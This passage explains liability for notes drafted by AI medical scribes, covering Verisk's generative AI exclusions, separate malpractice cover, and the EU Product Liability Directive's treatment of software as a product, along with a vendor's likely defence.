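Insurance cover for AI-drafted notes is also unsettled. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. Malpractice insurance is separate, so these exclusions do not determine whether a doctor is covered for an AI-drafted note. A clinic would be wise to get its malpractice insurer's answer in writing.

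The EU is making it easier to sue the manufacturer. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured patient will have to prove only that the product was defective and caused the harm, not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer's liability to the patient also stays the same if someone else, such as a doctor who missed the error, contributed to the harm.

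A scribe vendor would probably respond that its product was not defective, because the instructions told doctors to review every note. A court would have to decide how much safety people are entitled to expect from a scribe that comes with that instruction. Evidence that doctors routinely miss a particular error, and that the vendor knew it, would make the instruction a much weaker defence.
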